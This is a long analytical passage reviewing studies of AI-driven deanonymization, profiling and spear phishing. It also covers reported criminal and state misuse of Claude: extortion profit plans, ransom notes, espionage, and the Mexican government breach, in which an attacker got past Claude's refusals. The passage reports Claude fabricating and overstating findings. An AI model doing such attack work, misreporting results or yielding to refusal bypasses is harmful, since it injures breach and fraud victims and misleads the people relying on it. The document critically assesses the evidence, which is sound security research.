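The people in these tests were probably easier to find than most. A user who links a forum account to LinkedIn is not trying to hide, and may have mentioned employers and projects that a careful person would leave out. Lermen and colleagues accept that their recall figures may therefore be too high. But they argue that the rate of wrong guesses should carry over to real targets, because a well-calibrated attacker can decline to name anyone when the evidence is weak.

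Anthropic's interviews are a better test of this, because nobody selected the participants for having revealed their names. *Agentic LLMs as Powerful Deanonymizers* (Li, 2026) was the first paper to use them for this. Of the 125 scientists, 24 had mentioned published work, and a model with web search found the publication for six of them. Each attempt cost less than $0.50 and took about four minutes. Lermen and colleagues count these as six identities, but Li claims less, because a paper with several authors only narrows the search, while a thesis has one author and so identifies the interviewee. Lermen and colleagues named nine of the 125 scientists (7%), but could not confirm those names either.

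Some of the scientists had criticised colleagues or described uses of AI that might break their employer's rules, so being identified could hurt them. Li told Anthropic about the results within a day of the release and suggested taking the interviews down, at least temporarily. Anthropic replied that participants had agreed to have their transcripts released, and that the redaction was "an additional courtesy, not a privacy safeguard". It clarified the description of the data but left the interviews online. The risk may also grow with time. In a seventh case, the scientist's main project was probably still under review, and its publication would make that person easier to find.

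Wen and Li (2026), in *AgentDoxx*, extended the search to all 1,250 interviews, most of them with people in ordinary jobs, and found 43 likely matches, or 3.4%. They also had a model write 822 artificial interviews based on real people who had answered questions about themselves on Reddit. The five best set-ups, two of which used open-weight models, named the right person in 47% to 48% of these artificial interviews.

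Much of the gap between 3.4% and 48% arises because the artificial interviews drew their details from web pages about their subjects, so there was always something for a search to find. The methods also differed. The researchers searched the real interviews with a small model and kept a name only if it came up in at least three of four runs. This may have excluded some correct names, but nobody has confirmed that the 43 they kept are correct.

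Two results from the same study suggest that error rates may not carry over to new targets. In the artificial interviews, the models' confident answers were right 90% of the time for professors but only 48% of the time for actors. Professors have their own publication lists, while an actor shares each credit with a large cast. In the real interviews, the small model confidently named a person at least once in 72 cases, but only 42 of those names stayed consistent across repeated runs. The other 30 may still have been correct, but an attacker who ran the search only once would not have known that they were inconsistent.

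No study has measured how well these methods work on people who hide carefully, because researchers cannot check the answers for someone who has never revealed their identity. Wen and Li's test of false details gives some indication. In 143 artificial interviews that at least one set-up had solved, they replaced some true details with plausible false ones. Average success fell from 75% to 34%, and every set-up failed on 44 of the interviews. Some models flagged the contradictions but labelled them transcription errors and still named the right person.

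### One text, or only a name

Models can sometimes identify a writer without searching. Three of the open-weight models that Wen and Li tested named the right person in 15% to 28% of the artificial interviews from memory alone. *Frontier models need only one text to unmask its human or AI author* (2026) tested whether models could identify a writer from a single text, with no web access, candidate list or writing samples. Claude Fable 5.2 identified who wrote 55% of about 15,000 anonymous reviews that had never been public, written for ICML, a machine-learning conference, in 2020. For comments by Reddit users with more than 500 posts in the past year, it gave the right username 69% of the time, though a username doesn't necessarily reveal the person's real name.

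Scores on the reviews varied widely between models, from 5.4% for DeepSeek V4.1 Flash to 55.4% for Fable, according to 一水 (2026) in *审稿人匿名的时代结束了！Claude一句话就能找出谁是谁*, a report for the Chinese technology outlet QbitAI. The report adds that Fable identified who wrote 56% of 398 private reviews from other conferences, so the result does not depend on one conference's reviewers.

Conference reviewers are unusually exposed because they publish papers under their own names in a specialised field. The model was more accurate when it had seen more of a person's writing in training, so someone who has published little is less at risk from this method. Even for the reviewers, 45% of attempts failed, so an attacker who acted on every name could accuse many innocent people.

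*AI Agents Enable Mass Profiling* (Paleka, Lermen and colleagues, December 2026), which shares three authors with the February study, added the comparison with human investigators that the earlier study lacked. It started with named volunteers instead of pseudonyms. Agents matched professional investigators on intrusive questions about the volunteers' families, relationships and location, at one-eighteenth of the cost. 爱范儿's *AI 已经能开盒所有人* (2026), a Chinese press account, gives the costs as $16 for the agents and nearly $300 for the investigators.

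The agents also compiled full dossiers on about 140 people, at around $100 each, and 89 of the subjects read their own. On average, they rated the accuracy 8.2 out of 10, and their median estimate was that a person would need 30 hours to do the same work. One dossier revealed an affair that the volunteer believed was well hidden, because the agent had found that two relationships overlapped. According to 爱范儿, 27% of the readers thought their dossier could seriously harm them or someone close to them.

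An attacker could combine the two methods by linking a pseudonym to a name for a few dollars and then ordering a dossier on that person. A false match would be hard to notice from the dossier, because it could be accurate and still describe the wrong person.

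## Researching a person in order to write a convincing phishing message

Once an attacker knows who someone is, they can also use public traces of that person to deceive them. In phishing, the attacker poses as someone the recipient would trust, so that the recipient will open a harmful link, hand over a password or send money. Mass phishing sends the same text to thousands of people, so it can only mention things many of them have in common, such as a bank. Spear phishing targets one person and may mention their job, colleagues or current projects.

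Attackers used to research and write tailored phishing messages by hand, according to the survey *LLM agents security duality* (2026). This took a lot of work, so they saved it for valuable targets. *A Large-Scale Study of Personalized Phishing using Large Language Models* (Czybik, Kouam and colleagues, 2026) cites a security company's estimate that spear phishing makes up 0.1% of phishing emails but is linked to 66% of data breaches. The choice of targets probably explains some of that difference.

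### The 2024 trial

*Evaluating Large Language Models' Capability to Launch Fully Automated Spear Phishing Campaigns* (Heiding, Lermen and colleagues, 2024) tested whether models could both research targets and write the phishing emails. The researchers recruited 101 people through flyers and email lists around universities, offering a $5 gift card or donation. Participants gave their university and field of work and agreed to receive what the researchers called targeted marketing emails. They did not know that the emails would imitate phishing or that the researchers would record who clicked. An ethics board approved this deception, the links led only to a survey, and the researchers explained the study to participants afterwards.

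The researchers assigned participants at random to four groups.

| Message | Tailoring | Clicked |
|---|---|---|
| Adapted spam | same text for the whole group | 12% |
| Written by human experts | same text for the whole group | 54% |
| Researched and written by models | individual | 54% |
| The same, with a person correcting it | individual | 56% |

The models' messages clearly beat ordinary spam. The trial is much weaker evidence that they match those of human experts, because each group had only about 25 people. With a 95% margin of error, the true rate for the fully automated messages could be from about 35% to 71%. The experts also didn't research anyone individually. They wrote one message to suit a group of students and academics, and the researchers who ran the trial doubt this would work on a larger and more varied audience.

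The comparison has another problem. The journal version of the study, *Evaluating large language models' ability to automate spear phishing* (Heiding, Lermen and colleagues, 2026), reports that a formatting error changed how the link appeared in 11 of the 24 expert emails, and that 72% of the people who got those emails clicked. That is 8 of 11, which leaves 5 of 13, or 38%, for the emails without the error. These numbers are too small to show that the error mattered, but they make the experts' 54% a shaky benchmark.

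The automated profiles were accurate and useful in 88% of cases. In another 8% the tool found the right person but little useful information, and in 4% it profiled the wrong person. Participants had made the search easier by supplying their university and field. Academics also leave unusually good public records, which is why *Profiling for Pennies* (2026) chose 30 computer scientists for a similar test and treats them as a worst case.

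To estimate the time saved, two of the researchers did the work by hand for four targets. They needed about 23 minutes to research each person and 10 to write the email. The automated process cost roughly four cents per email. By comparison, 34 minutes of work costs about $19 at the US average wage used in the study, or about $1.25 at the world average wage used in the journal version. A gang that pays low wages therefore saves much less by automating, though still around thirty times the cost of the model.

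The four-cent figure also excludes the cost of building the tool. The paper estimates that this took 260 hours of skilled work, or $16,120. That is about $160 for each person in the trial, but would be about $3 each if spread over 5,000 targets. Coding agents have probably reduced that cost since 2024.

### Larger trials, employees and older people

Czybik and colleagues ran a much bigger test on 7,741 employees of a German university. Staff could not opt out because the test was part of the university's compulsory phishing training, but their elected council had approved the training and the researchers analysed clicks anonymously. The system started with only a work email address, searched the web for information about its owner, and had models write a message. It found public information on 52% of the staff.

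For comparison, a senior researcher with expertise in phishing wrote to 100 people by hand, spending seven minutes on each. Other staff received a generic message.

| Message | People | Clicked |
|---|---|---|
| Tailored by models | 3,310 | 10.0% |
| Tailored by hand | 100 | 24.2% |
| Generic, written by a model | 2,165 | 3.7% |
| Generic, written by a person | 2,166 | 4.1% |

The paper concludes that tailoring by models "almost triples" the click rate. That probably overstates the effect, because everyone who got a tailored message had information about them online, while most of those who got a generic one did not. The researchers did send generic messages to about 600 people who had such information online, and on average about 6% of them clicked. Compared with that group, tailoring less than doubled the rate.

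Having more information about a person did not make the models' messages more effective either. About 12% of people with small or medium-sized profiles clicked, but only 6.3% of those with the largest profiles did. That was barely more than the 5% to 6% of similar people who clicked on generic messages. Czybik and colleagues found that the models paraphrased more and kept fewer concrete details when the profiles were long. People with a large public presence may also be more wary of unexpected emails.

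In both trials, messages tailored by models beat mass phishing. The models matched skilled people in the 2024 trial, but the human in the German trial did 2.4 times as well as the models. One likely reason is that this person researched each target, which the experts in the 2024 trial had not done. Another is that Czybik and colleagues used small open-weight models on their own hardware. When they tried ChatGPT with a few consenting people, it produced better profiles, though they did not measure clicks. Much stronger models have come out since both trials, so the German result is a poor guide to what an attacker could achieve now.

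Other comparisons are more favourable to the models. SecurityWeek reports that in tests by Hoxhunt, model-written messages did 31% worse than those of human experts in 2023 and 24% better by March 2025. But Hoxhunt sells phishing training and gains from a growing threat. *A Lightweight Defense Mechanism against Next Generation of Phishing Emails* (2026) describes an 11-month study of about 9,000 university staff, in which model-written emails that seemed to come from inside the organisation worked as well as human-written ones. However, according to Czybik and colleagues, the emails in that study were not tailored to individuals.

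How much a model helps therefore depends on what the attacker would have done without one. A criminal who would have sent everyone the same email gets noticeably more clicks for a few cents per person. A skilled attacker targeting one company director could already spend a day on the research, and these trials give little reason to think a model would improve the result.

The evidence on older people is about model-written messages in general. Heiding and Lermen (2025), in *Can AI Models be Jailbroken to Phish Elderly Victims?*, recruited 108 volunteers through two seniors' organisations in California for what they described as a behavioural study on emails. They sent each person one to three messages, 268 in total, and 12 people (11%) clicked on one. The messages came from templates and used no research on individuals, and the study had no human-written messages for comparison. It therefore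 cannot show whether tailoring works better on older people, or whether using a model made any difference.

The students' rate of 54% was also five times the pensioners', but this does not show that students are five times as easy to deceive. *Breaking Bad Email Habits* (2026) describes an earlier experiment on 7,225 undergraduates in which one message had a click rate of 37.3%, compared with an average of 13.3% across all messages. The choice of story can therefore change the rate at least as much as tailoring appeared to in the German trial. Participants also had different expectations, because the students with the 54% rate had signed up for personalised emails, while the German staff had received a phishing warning a week earlier.

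### What it costs to profile one person

Three of the studies measured the cost of automated reconnaissance, the gathering of information about a target before an attack.

| Study | What the system produced | Cost per person |
|---|---|---|
| Heiding and colleagues, 2024 | profile and email | about $0.04 |
| Czybik and colleagues, 2026 | profile and email | less than $0.03 |
| *Social-HUMINT*, 2026 | profile | $0.14 to $0.18 |

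*Social-HUMINT* (2026) profiled 14 participants in about eight and a half minutes each. The German system took about 45 seconds per person on one graphics processor of the kind available to rent. These profiles are far less detailed than the $100 dossiers that volunteers judged in the profiling study of December 2026, but a phishing message may need only two or three correct facts.

The cost per click is more informative than the cost per email. The 3,310 tailored messages in the German trial cost about $100, at three cents each, and produced 330 clicks, or 30 cents per click. The human writer spent 11 hours and 40 minutes on messages that produced 24 clicks, about half an hour per click. The human's messages worked better, but the models were far cheaper for an attacker who doesn't mind which employee clicks.

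Language models still make mistakes when researching a person. *LLM agents security duality* describes one system that collected email addresses with 95.9% accuracy but phone numbers with only 71.4%. Such errors matter mainly to an attacker who has one target and only one chance to deceive them.

### From a click to a loss

Heiding and Lermen describe the 12 older people who clicked as "compromised", but the click only opened a page about the study. In a real attack, the victim usually must also do something else, such as enter a password or approve a payment. *Assessing Spear-Phishing Website Generation in Large Language Model Coding Agents* (2026) points out that a click alone is often not enough, because security software checks links and blocks automatic downloads. Someone else may also stop the loss even after the victim is persuaded. One of the 12, a retired physician aged 85, had recently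 almost lost money in a real scam, but the bank declined the transaction.

In the study of 9,000 staff, nearly 10% of recipients disclosed their login details. This is much closer to harm than a click, though a second login check can still make a stolen password useless.

Nobody has good figures for how often a click on a phishing link leads to money. Heiding and colleagues used rates from legitimate online marketing, where between 0.6% and 7.9% of clicks end in a sale, depending on the industry. They also assumed that each successful fraud brings in $136. On these assumptions, an automated email earns between 44 cents and $5.78 on average, a thirteenfold range that comes entirely from the marketing rates. Their headline estimate that automation makes phishing up to 50 times more profitable uses the same assumptions and leaves out the time needed to turn a click into money.

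A low success rate matters less to someone attacking an organisation, because one working login may be enough. At a rate of 0.6%, the 330 clicks in the German trial would give about two successes.

How researchers recruited and prepared participants could have raised or lowered the click rates. In the 2024 trial, people expected relevant emails from strangers, which probably made them more trusting. But only 60 of the 101 either clicked or claimed their reward within a week, so some of the others may never have read the message. The older volunteers knew they were in a study about emails and got several within days, and the German staff had instructions to delete anything suspicious. Both groups were probably more careful than usual.

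Mail filters had little effect on the measured rates. The German university set its filter to let the trial's messages through, and Heiding and colleagues had toned down their spam message because email services sometimes blocked the original. In a separate test, the university's commercial filter flagged only 1 of 3,949 messages, so using it in the trial would hardly have changed the result.

A filter based on a language model might do better. In tests by Heiding and colleagues, Claude 3.5 Sonnet flagged about 97% of 363 phishing emails and none of 18 legitimate ones. Eighteen emails are too few to show that it would not flag legitimate mail in everyday use, and a filter that hides even 1% of a company's real messages would cause constant trouble.

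### What breached data might add

No published trial appears to have isolated the effect of adding breached data to a public profile. The trials with automated research used information that anyone could find online, so their click rates don't directly measure how well an attacker would do who also has a company's personnel files or a shop's order records.

*Engineered Persuasion* (Francia, Hansen and colleagues, 2026) asked 180 US workers for details of their jobs, which a model used to write simulated phishing emails with four levels of detail. The lowest level named only the workplace. The highest added the person's name, title and duties, a coworker's first name and a shared project, which an outsider might learn from stolen internal emails. People said they would open the link in 31.9% of responses at the lowest level and 43.0% at the highest. Among responses that rejected the email,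 the share that chose to report it fell from 37% to 28%, which could delay a warning to colleagues.

Participants knew that every message was fake and only said what they would do, so the difference between levels is more informative than the percentages. They had also supplied the personal details themselves, so the details were current and correct. Stolen data often isn't, as the ten-year-old passwords in Hunt's collection showed. When participants commented on personal details, a third of their remarks were negative, usually because something was wrong or vague. An outdated job title from an old breach could therefore make a message less convincing than leaving the job title out.

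*Network Intrusion Detection* (2025) describes earlier research in real workplaces, where model-written emails were especially persuasive when they drew on an organisation's internal information. This does not show how much of the persuasiveness came from the information and how much from the model. Simple software can copy a name and an order number from a stolen table into a template, so a model should help most when the useful facts are in long email threads.

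A trial could separate these effects by comparing public data, breached data and both together, with and without a model, but it would be hard to get approved. *Context-Aware Spear Phishing* (2026) used only public social media posts, and even so it measured only how suspicious people found its messages, because testing them on the individuals they targeted would raise substantial ethical concerns.

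## Three operations that Anthropic reported in 2025

Anthropic investigates people who misuse its Claude models, so it can show some of what attackers do with language models in practice, which trials on volunteers and old archives can't. Its *Threat Intelligence Report* (2025), published in August, describes a forum member who profiled the victims of infostealers and an extortionist who attacked at least 17 organisations. *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025), published in November, describes a group of spies who targeted about 30 organisations.

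Anthropic can read what an attacker asks Claude and how Claude responds, but it can't see whether a victim pays. It therefore has much stronger evidence of what Claude did than of how much Claude helped.

### Profiles from infostealer logs

A member of XSS, a Russian-language hacking forum, used Claude to analyse infostealer logs. According to Anthropic, the member sorted the websites in each log into categories such as social media and games, tracked how often the victim visited them and ranked the victim's interests. They also looked for browsing habits that might leave the victim open to attack.

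Anthropic doesn't make clear whether Claude read the logs itself or helped write a program that did. If Claude read them, the forum member had to pay for the model's work on every new victim. A finished program would cost almost nothing to run and would keep working after Anthropic closed the account.

Much of this work doesn't need a language model. Any programmer can count visits, and the web filters that many offices use already sort sites into categories. A thief looking for people with money can search the logs for the names of banks and cryptocurrency exchanges. A model would help more with obscure sites and with describing a person from a list of sites, as Hunt did by eye from one subscriber's list of casinos and VPN services. Anthropic credits the forum member with "advanced data processing capabilities", so the member could probably have built a simpler version without a model.

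Anthropic infers that the profiles allowed more sophisticated targeting in later attacks, but it reports no such attack. It also doesn't say how many victims the forum member profiled or how accurate the profiles were.

The forum member also demonstrated the tool to other criminals, and so had a reason to make it look impressive. Anthropic doesn't say how much of its account comes from that demonstration rather than from its own records. The case is one page long, and its sentence about using Claude to refine "evasion techniques" appears word for word in the same report's account of a malware developer. The sentence fits the malware better, because a program that sorts browsing records has little need to avoid detection.

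### One operator and at least 17 organisations

Anthropic calls the extortionist GTG-2002. This operator relied on data extortion and encrypted nothing. The victims included government bodies, healthcare providers, emergency services and religious institutions. Gizmodo reports that the operation lasted more than three months and that Jacob Klein, Anthropic's head of threat intelligence, thought one person outside the United States ran it.

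Anthropic describes the 17 organisations as "potentially" affected within a single month. The whole operation could have affected more, and fewer than 17 may have lost anything sensitive.

Claude helped the operator break into a defence contractor, several healthcare providers and a financial institution. It extracted Social Security numbers, bank details, patient information and documents about weapons technology subject to US export restrictions. It then organised thousands of individual records so that the operator could make money from them.

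Claude also wrote what Anthropic calls "profit plans". One example lists an organisation's budget, cash, salaries and donation records, then compares several ways to profit from them. The operator could threaten the organisation, sell the data to other criminals or blackmail the largest donors one by one. The plan includes estimates of the revenue and of the chance that the victim would pay.

The ransom notes quoted the victim's financial figures and number of employees, and made threats based on the regulations in its industry. Victims had 48 to 72 hours to respond before the penalties began to rise. Anthropic puts the demands at $75,000 to $500,000 in Bitcoin, but says elsewhere in the same report that some exceeded $500,000.

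Carlini and colleagues had predicted this kind of tailored extortion three months earlier, and GTG-2002 shows that at least one criminal was already attempting it. The operator targeted organisations, though, where a single payment could cover the cost of reading a lot of stolen data. The plan to blackmail individual donors is closer to the extortion of ordinary people that Carlini and colleagues warned about, but Anthropic doesn't report that the operator contacted any donors.

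It is hard to judge how good Claude's work was because Anthropic labels the plans and notes in its report as "simulated" and replaces most of the details with short descriptions in brackets. This protects the victims and avoids giving criminals a template, but outsiders can't tell whether the real notes were frightening or full of mistakes.

#### What the operator could have done without Claude

Older tools could have done some of this work. Pattern matching finds Social Security numbers, and a few thousand records is small compared with the average leak in Lab 1's study. An organisation's annual accounts give its revenue and cash on the first few pages, so an extortionist with the accounts does not need a model to see roughly what the victim could afford.

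Turning all this into a plan and a set of threats takes more effort. DragonForce's analysis service does this for larger victims and, at its top rate of 23%, would take $17,250 of a $75,000 ransom. GTG-2002 could have Claude do similar work for every victim, large or small, without joining a ransomware group or sharing the proceeds. Anthropic doesn't say what the operator spent on Claude, but the amount was probably far less than DragonForce would have charged.

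The model therefore plausibly helped with this part of the operation. It would mainly have saved the operator time and fees, since for the larger victims the operator could have bought much the same analysis elsewhere.

Anthropic concludes that one operator with AI can have the impact of "an entire cybercriminal team". It observed one operator use a model for a wide range of tasks against many victims, but did not compare this with what the same person, or a similar one, could achieve with ordinary criminal tools. The number of victims doesn't establish how much the model added either, because CL0P copied data from thousands of organisations in 2023 by exploiting one flaw.

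The operator also brought some knowledge to the work, giving Claude standing instructions on preferred methods and which targets to put first. Anthropic stresses that Claude still made some decisions itself, including which data to take. In November, however, when Anthropic wanted to show that the espionage campaign was more autonomous, it described the people in the earlier operation as "very much in the loop". GTG-2002 looks much more like a capable criminal working faster than like the low-skilled ransomware seller in the same August report.

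#### Whether anyone paid

Anthropic also writes that Claude calculated "optimal" ransom amounts. Anthropic could see Claude proposing sums based on the victims' finances, but to know that a sum was optimal, it would need to know who paid and who would have paid more. Anthropic gives no total for ransoms received, and Gizmodo found it unclear how many victims had paid anything.

Published figures give only a rough idea of the possible income. If each of the 17 organisations received one demand within the reported range, the demands totalled between $1.3 million and $8.5 million. About a quarter of the theft-only victims in Coveware's data paid in late 2025. At that rate, four of the 17 would have paid, and full payment would have brought in $300,000 to $2 million. At the MOVEit campaign's 2.5% payment rate, there is about a 65% chance that none of them paid.

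Tailored threats might have a higher payment rate than either of these, which is the main reason for attackers to have a model read the stolen files. But accurate figures in a ransom note don't change the reasons Coveware gives for refusing to pay. A victim's financial accounts show how much it can afford, which may be much more than the attacker's silence is worth to it.

### What the spies did with stolen data

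Anthropic detected the espionage campaign in mid-September 2025 and calls the group behind it GTG-1002. The group targeted large technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies, and Anthropic confirmed a handful of successful intrusions. In December, Logan Graham, who leads the Anthropic team that studies dangerous capabilities in models, testified under oath about the campaign. Most of the attempts had failed, according to his written statement in the House Committee on Homeland Security's *The Quantum, AI, and Cloud Landscape* (2026).

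Anthropic attributes the campaign with high confidence to a Chinese state-sponsored group. It inferred this from the group's network infrastructure, choice of targets and working hours, which included lunch breaks and followed Chinese holidays. China's foreign ministry responded that China does not support hacking.

Governments gain less than small criminal gangs from being able to read stolen data with little human labor, but the campaign is still useful evidence because Anthropic describes how the model handled stolen data in more detail than it does for either of the August cases.

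The human operators chose the targets and built software that passed tasks to Claude and collected the results. At one technology company, Claude searched databases, picked out proprietary information and sorted its findings by their value as intelligence. Anthropic found that Claude worked with more autonomy at this stage than at any other. It gives approximate times for two examples from the campaign:

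| Task | Claude's work | Human work |
|---|---|---|
| Finding and exploiting a flaw | 1 to 4 hours | 2 to 10 minutes |
| Copying and analysing a database | 2 to 6 hours | 5 to 20 minutes |

In the database example, Claude did the first pass of reading, which used to require a person. It copied account details, identified the accounts with the most access, sorted the material by sensitivity and usefulness, and wrote a summary. An operator read the summary and approved what to take out of the victim's network.

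However, a database is easier to search than a collection of office documents. Ordinary software can list accounts and show which have administrator rights. Deciding which company secrets would interest a government is harder, and Anthropic gives no measure of how well Claude did it. The operators saw only the summary, so they may not have known what it left out.

### How much of the work Claude did

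Anthropic's best-known claim is that AI did 80% to 90% of the work, but its descriptions of that work vary. The full report applies the figure to "tactical" work, which excludes choosing targets and deciding whether to proceed. A web summary that Anthropic (2025) published under the same title applies it to the whole campaign. Graham told Congress that AI did 80% to 90% of the work that previously required humans.

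The human share of the work depends on whether it is measured in tasks or in time. A share of tasks depends on how finely the work is divided, because one approval by an operator could count as much as one network scan or one hundredth as much. Measured in time, the human share in the two published examples is only about 3% to 5%, comparing the shortest times with each other and the longest with each other. Anthropic's figure of 10% to 20% must therefore include other human work or measure something besides time.

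It may also leave out much of the human effort. Klein said that building the software was the hardest part and took a lot of human work, according to CyberScoop's *China’s ‘autonomous’ AI-powered hacking campaign still required a ton of human work*. Anthropic doesn't say how long this took. This work matters less if the group could reuse the software on many targets, as with the phishing tool that took 260 hours to build, but about 30 targets is not many.

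Anthropic based the percentage on the speed, volume and pattern of requests. At its peak, the group sent thousands of requests, often several per second. Anthropic first gave the speed as thousands per second in its web summary, then corrected this the next day. Even the corrected speed rules out a person typing each request, but it doesn't show how much judgement went into the answers, since ordinary scanning software also works faster than anyone can type.

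Anthropic also noticed that the group put far more data into Claude than Claude produced as text. Anthropic says this confirms that Claude was analysing stolen information instead of writing explanations for people to read. The imbalance is reasonable evidence, but processing the long output of a network scan would produce the same pattern. Anthropic could read the material itself, which should be better evidence than the volume, but published none of it.

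Graham's written statement gives another estimate, which it calls preliminary, that Claude did the work of a ten-person team managed by one operator. Klein gave CyberScoop a similar figure. Neither explained how Anthropic arrived at the estimate.

The figure of ten people is a poor measure of how much the model helped, because the group would still have automated some of the work without it. The group relied overwhelmingly on open-source hacking tools that already automate parts of the work, and Graham acknowledged that the campaign produced no fundamentally new techniques. A fair test would measure how many targets skilled hackers could handle with those tools but no model, and Anthropic had no such comparison group.

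Claims about autonomy also varied with the audience. The web summary calls the operation the first documented large-scale cyberattack carried out "without substantial human intervention", but also mentions perhaps four to six critical human decisions per hacking campaign. CyberScoop counted at least four steps where a person had to check Claude's output or send Claude back to work. Klein told the outlet that the operation was "not fully automatic or fully agentic". Klein still worried about its speed and scale, because a person who only reviews and approves can oversee several intrusions at once.

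### Findings that Claude made up

Anthropic reports that Claude "frequently overstated findings and occasionally fabricated data". Some of the login details it reported didn't work, and some discoveries it presented as critical were public information. Graham added that Claude sometimes reported success when an attempt had failed. The operators therefore had to check everything, which slowed them down.

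Anthropic doesn't say what share of the findings was false. "Frequently" could mean one in three or one in twenty, and the web summary says only that Claude "occasionally" invented login details. The researchers in the Enron experiment counted the errors, but they tested one search at a time. In the espionage campaign, later steps depended on earlier ones, so a false report that Claude had broken into a server could waste hours of work.

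Attackers can easily catch a login that doesn't work, but to catch public information that looks secret, they have to recognise it or search for it elsewhere. A spy who mistakes public information for secret information sends headquarters a useless report, while an extortionist threatens to publish something that is already on the victim's website. The victim then learns that the extortionist may have nothing better.

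Anthropic mentions no such errors in the GTG-2002 case, although that operator used the same Claude product only a few months earlier. It seems likely that Claude made some, because the ransom notes were full of financial figures and regulations that it could get wrong. The victims may have noticed mistakes that Anthropic had no way to check.

The Stack describes an October 2025 report by the security company Volexity on UTA0388, a group thought to have links to China. Volexity concluded with high confidence that the group used language models, partly because its campaigns included "nonsensical decisions". Unlike Anthropic, Volexity did not rely on a model provider's records, so its report is useful independent evidence that attackers use language models. But Volexity treated the strange decisions as a sign of model use, so its report can't also prove that models cause them.

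An attacker eventually catches many of the model's false findings, but nobody notices when the model skips a valuable document. Models have also improved a lot since September 2025, so this campaign's error rate is weak evidence of how often models make errors for attackers now.

### The dispute over the November report

Many security researchers were unimpressed. Kevin Beaumont, a British researcher, wrote in a LinkedIn post quoted by CyberScoop that the report contained nothing defenders could act on. It had no indicators of compromise, details such as internet addresses and file fingerprints that let an organisation check whether the same attackers have been in its network. Beaumont added that the techniques were "off-the-shelf" and defenders could already detect them.

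Klein replied that Anthropic had privately shared indicators with technology firms, research labs and others that have information-sharing agreements with it. Graham told Congress that the recipients included other leading AI developers. This sharing partly answers the complaint that the report was useless to defenders, although organisations without such agreements still received nothing. Private sharing also doesn't help outsiders check Anthropic's account.

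A security specialist who writes as djnn complained that hardly any of the information was verifiable. The Stack quotes djnn asking which tools the attackers used, what information they took and who was at risk. Anthropic could probably have named the tools, which were open-source, without exposing a victim, but describing the stolen information in detail would have been riskier.

Jen Easterly, a former director of the US government's cybersecurity agency, gave Anthropic credit for disclosing the campaign but, according to CyberScoop, wrote that outsiders did not know which tasks AI had truly accelerated and which "could have been done with standard tooling". Easterly also wanted to know how often people had intervened and how reliable the results were. Murray (2025), in *An AI lab says Chinese-backed bots are running cyber espionage attacks*, reports that others in the industry also found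 the role of AI unclear.

Easterly's objection is the strongest one for judging how much the model helped the attackers, and Klein's reply about indicators doesn't address it. Graham confirmed in testimony a month later that most attempts failed and that the model made frequent errors, but he gave no error rate and no comparison with standard tools, so the objection remains unanswered.

Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, accused Anthropic of "scaring everyone with dubious studies" so that governments would regulate open-source models out of existence. Meta also had a stake in the argument because it had released open-weight models. A motive to exaggerate would be a reason to ask Anthropic for better evidence, but it would not show that the company invented the campaign.

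Anthropic has interests in how people see the case. It presents Claude as crucial for defending against such attacks, and it sells Claude to security companies. Graham also used the campaign to argue for restricting exports of advanced chips to China. But the report was also embarrassing, because it revealed that attackers had used Anthropic's product to break into other organisations. Graham acknowledged that Anthropic took up to two weeks to detect them.

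Tiffany Saade, an AI researcher at Cisco, doubted that the campaign was ordinary espionage. Saade told CyberScoop that Chinese state hackers could have used a private model, and that using a closely monitored American one made discovery likely. Saade suggested that they wanted to be seen, as a message to Washington, but there is no direct evidence for this. Graham's explanation, that they chose Claude because American models were the most capable, requires fewer assumptions.

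If Graham is right, some attackers will risk discovery to use a better model, while others will choose an open-weight model and never appear in a provider's records. Anthropic's cases cover only attackers it caught using Claude. Anthropic suggests that these cases probably reflect behaviour across all leading models, but it is inferring this from its own users.

Some of the confusion came from coverage such as CyberScoop's article, which begins with the claim that the group breached at least 30 organisations. Anthropic had reported about 30 targets and only a handful of successful intrusions.

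Anthropic has since met one of the critics' demands. Its *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), which covers operations that it disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026, includes indicators of compromise. *Anthropic caught Russia-linked spies using Claude in hacking operations* (Martin, 2026) reports that security experts largely welcomed the publication, but notes that Anthropic still gives no overall figures for the misuse it detects. Without those figures, outsiders can't tell whether GTG-2002 was a rare case or one of hundreds.

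## The breach of Mexican government agencies, 2025 to 2026

An attacker used Claude against Mexican government agencies and left the conversations exposed online, where outsiders could read them. For its own cases, Anthropic had decided what to publish. Gambit Security, an Israeli company, found the conversations while looking for signs of current attacks. It announced the breach in February 2026 and published a technical report, *The AI-Assisted Breach of Mexico's Government Infrastructure*, in April.

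According to Gambit, the attacker divided the work between two models. Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, carried out about 75% of the commands run on the victims' machines. During the attack, OpenAI's GPT-4.1 turned data from 305 of the victims' internal servers into 2,597 structured reports, which helped the attacker decide where to go next.

### From the tax authority to a water utility

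Paganini (2026), in *Claude code abused to steal 150GB in cyberattack on Mexican agencies*, reports that the attacker started with the federal tax authority in December 2025. Trend Micro's *Vibe Hacking* describes an exposed server that belonged to the same attacker. According to the conversations on it, the attacker compromised six government bodies between 27 December and 4 January.

The Star's *Hacker used Anthropic’s Claude to steal Mexican data trove* (2026), a republished Bloomberg story, reports that Claude at first warned the attacker about malicious intent and objected to a request to delete records of the intrusion. Trend Micro says Claude often refused when the attacker named a government body as the target. The attacker eventually got past these refusals, though Anthropic says Claude still refused occasional requests after that.

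The attacker was looking for the identities of government employees and asked Claude where else to find them. Curtis Simpson, Gambit's chief strategy officer, thinks this may mean some of the break-ins were opportunistic. If so, the model had more influence on the choice of victims here than in the espionage campaign, where people chose the targets.

In January the attacker broke into the office network of the water and drainage utility that serves the Monterrey area. Gambit asked Dragos, a company that specialises in industrial system security, to examine the intrusion. Dragos' *AI in the Breach* draws on more than 350 recovered files, most of them attack programs written by a model. While surveying the network, Claude found a server that connected the office computers to the systems that monitor and control industrial equipment. Claude identified the server's purpose and rated it a valuable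 target. It then tried a long list of passwords, but none worked, and Dragos found no sign that the attacker had reached the industrial systems.

According to Dragos, the attacker had not set out to find industrial systems and showed no meaningful knowledge of them. This is probably the clearest example in the breach of a model supplying knowledge the attacker lacked. A person could have looked up the product's name in a few minutes, but only after noticing that one server among many was worth looking up.

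By mid-February, when the attacks ended, the attacker had reportedly stolen tax, civil registry, health, electoral and procurement data. The security company SOCRadar also describes tools for looking up live government records and forging documents, including tax certificates that contained real government data. Because the data was real, these certificates could pass a check against official records. In February, Gambit still did not know what the attacker had done with the employees' identities, if anything.

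### What the 2,597 reports were for

An intruder who gets into a large network usually doesn't know how it is laid out. Every server has its own accounts, programs, settings and activity records. Most of this information is useless to the intruder, but it may include a password for a more important machine or a setting that shows where the tax authority keeps its main database. Ordinary programs can search for some of this information, but a person has had to work out what the results mean and which machine to try next.

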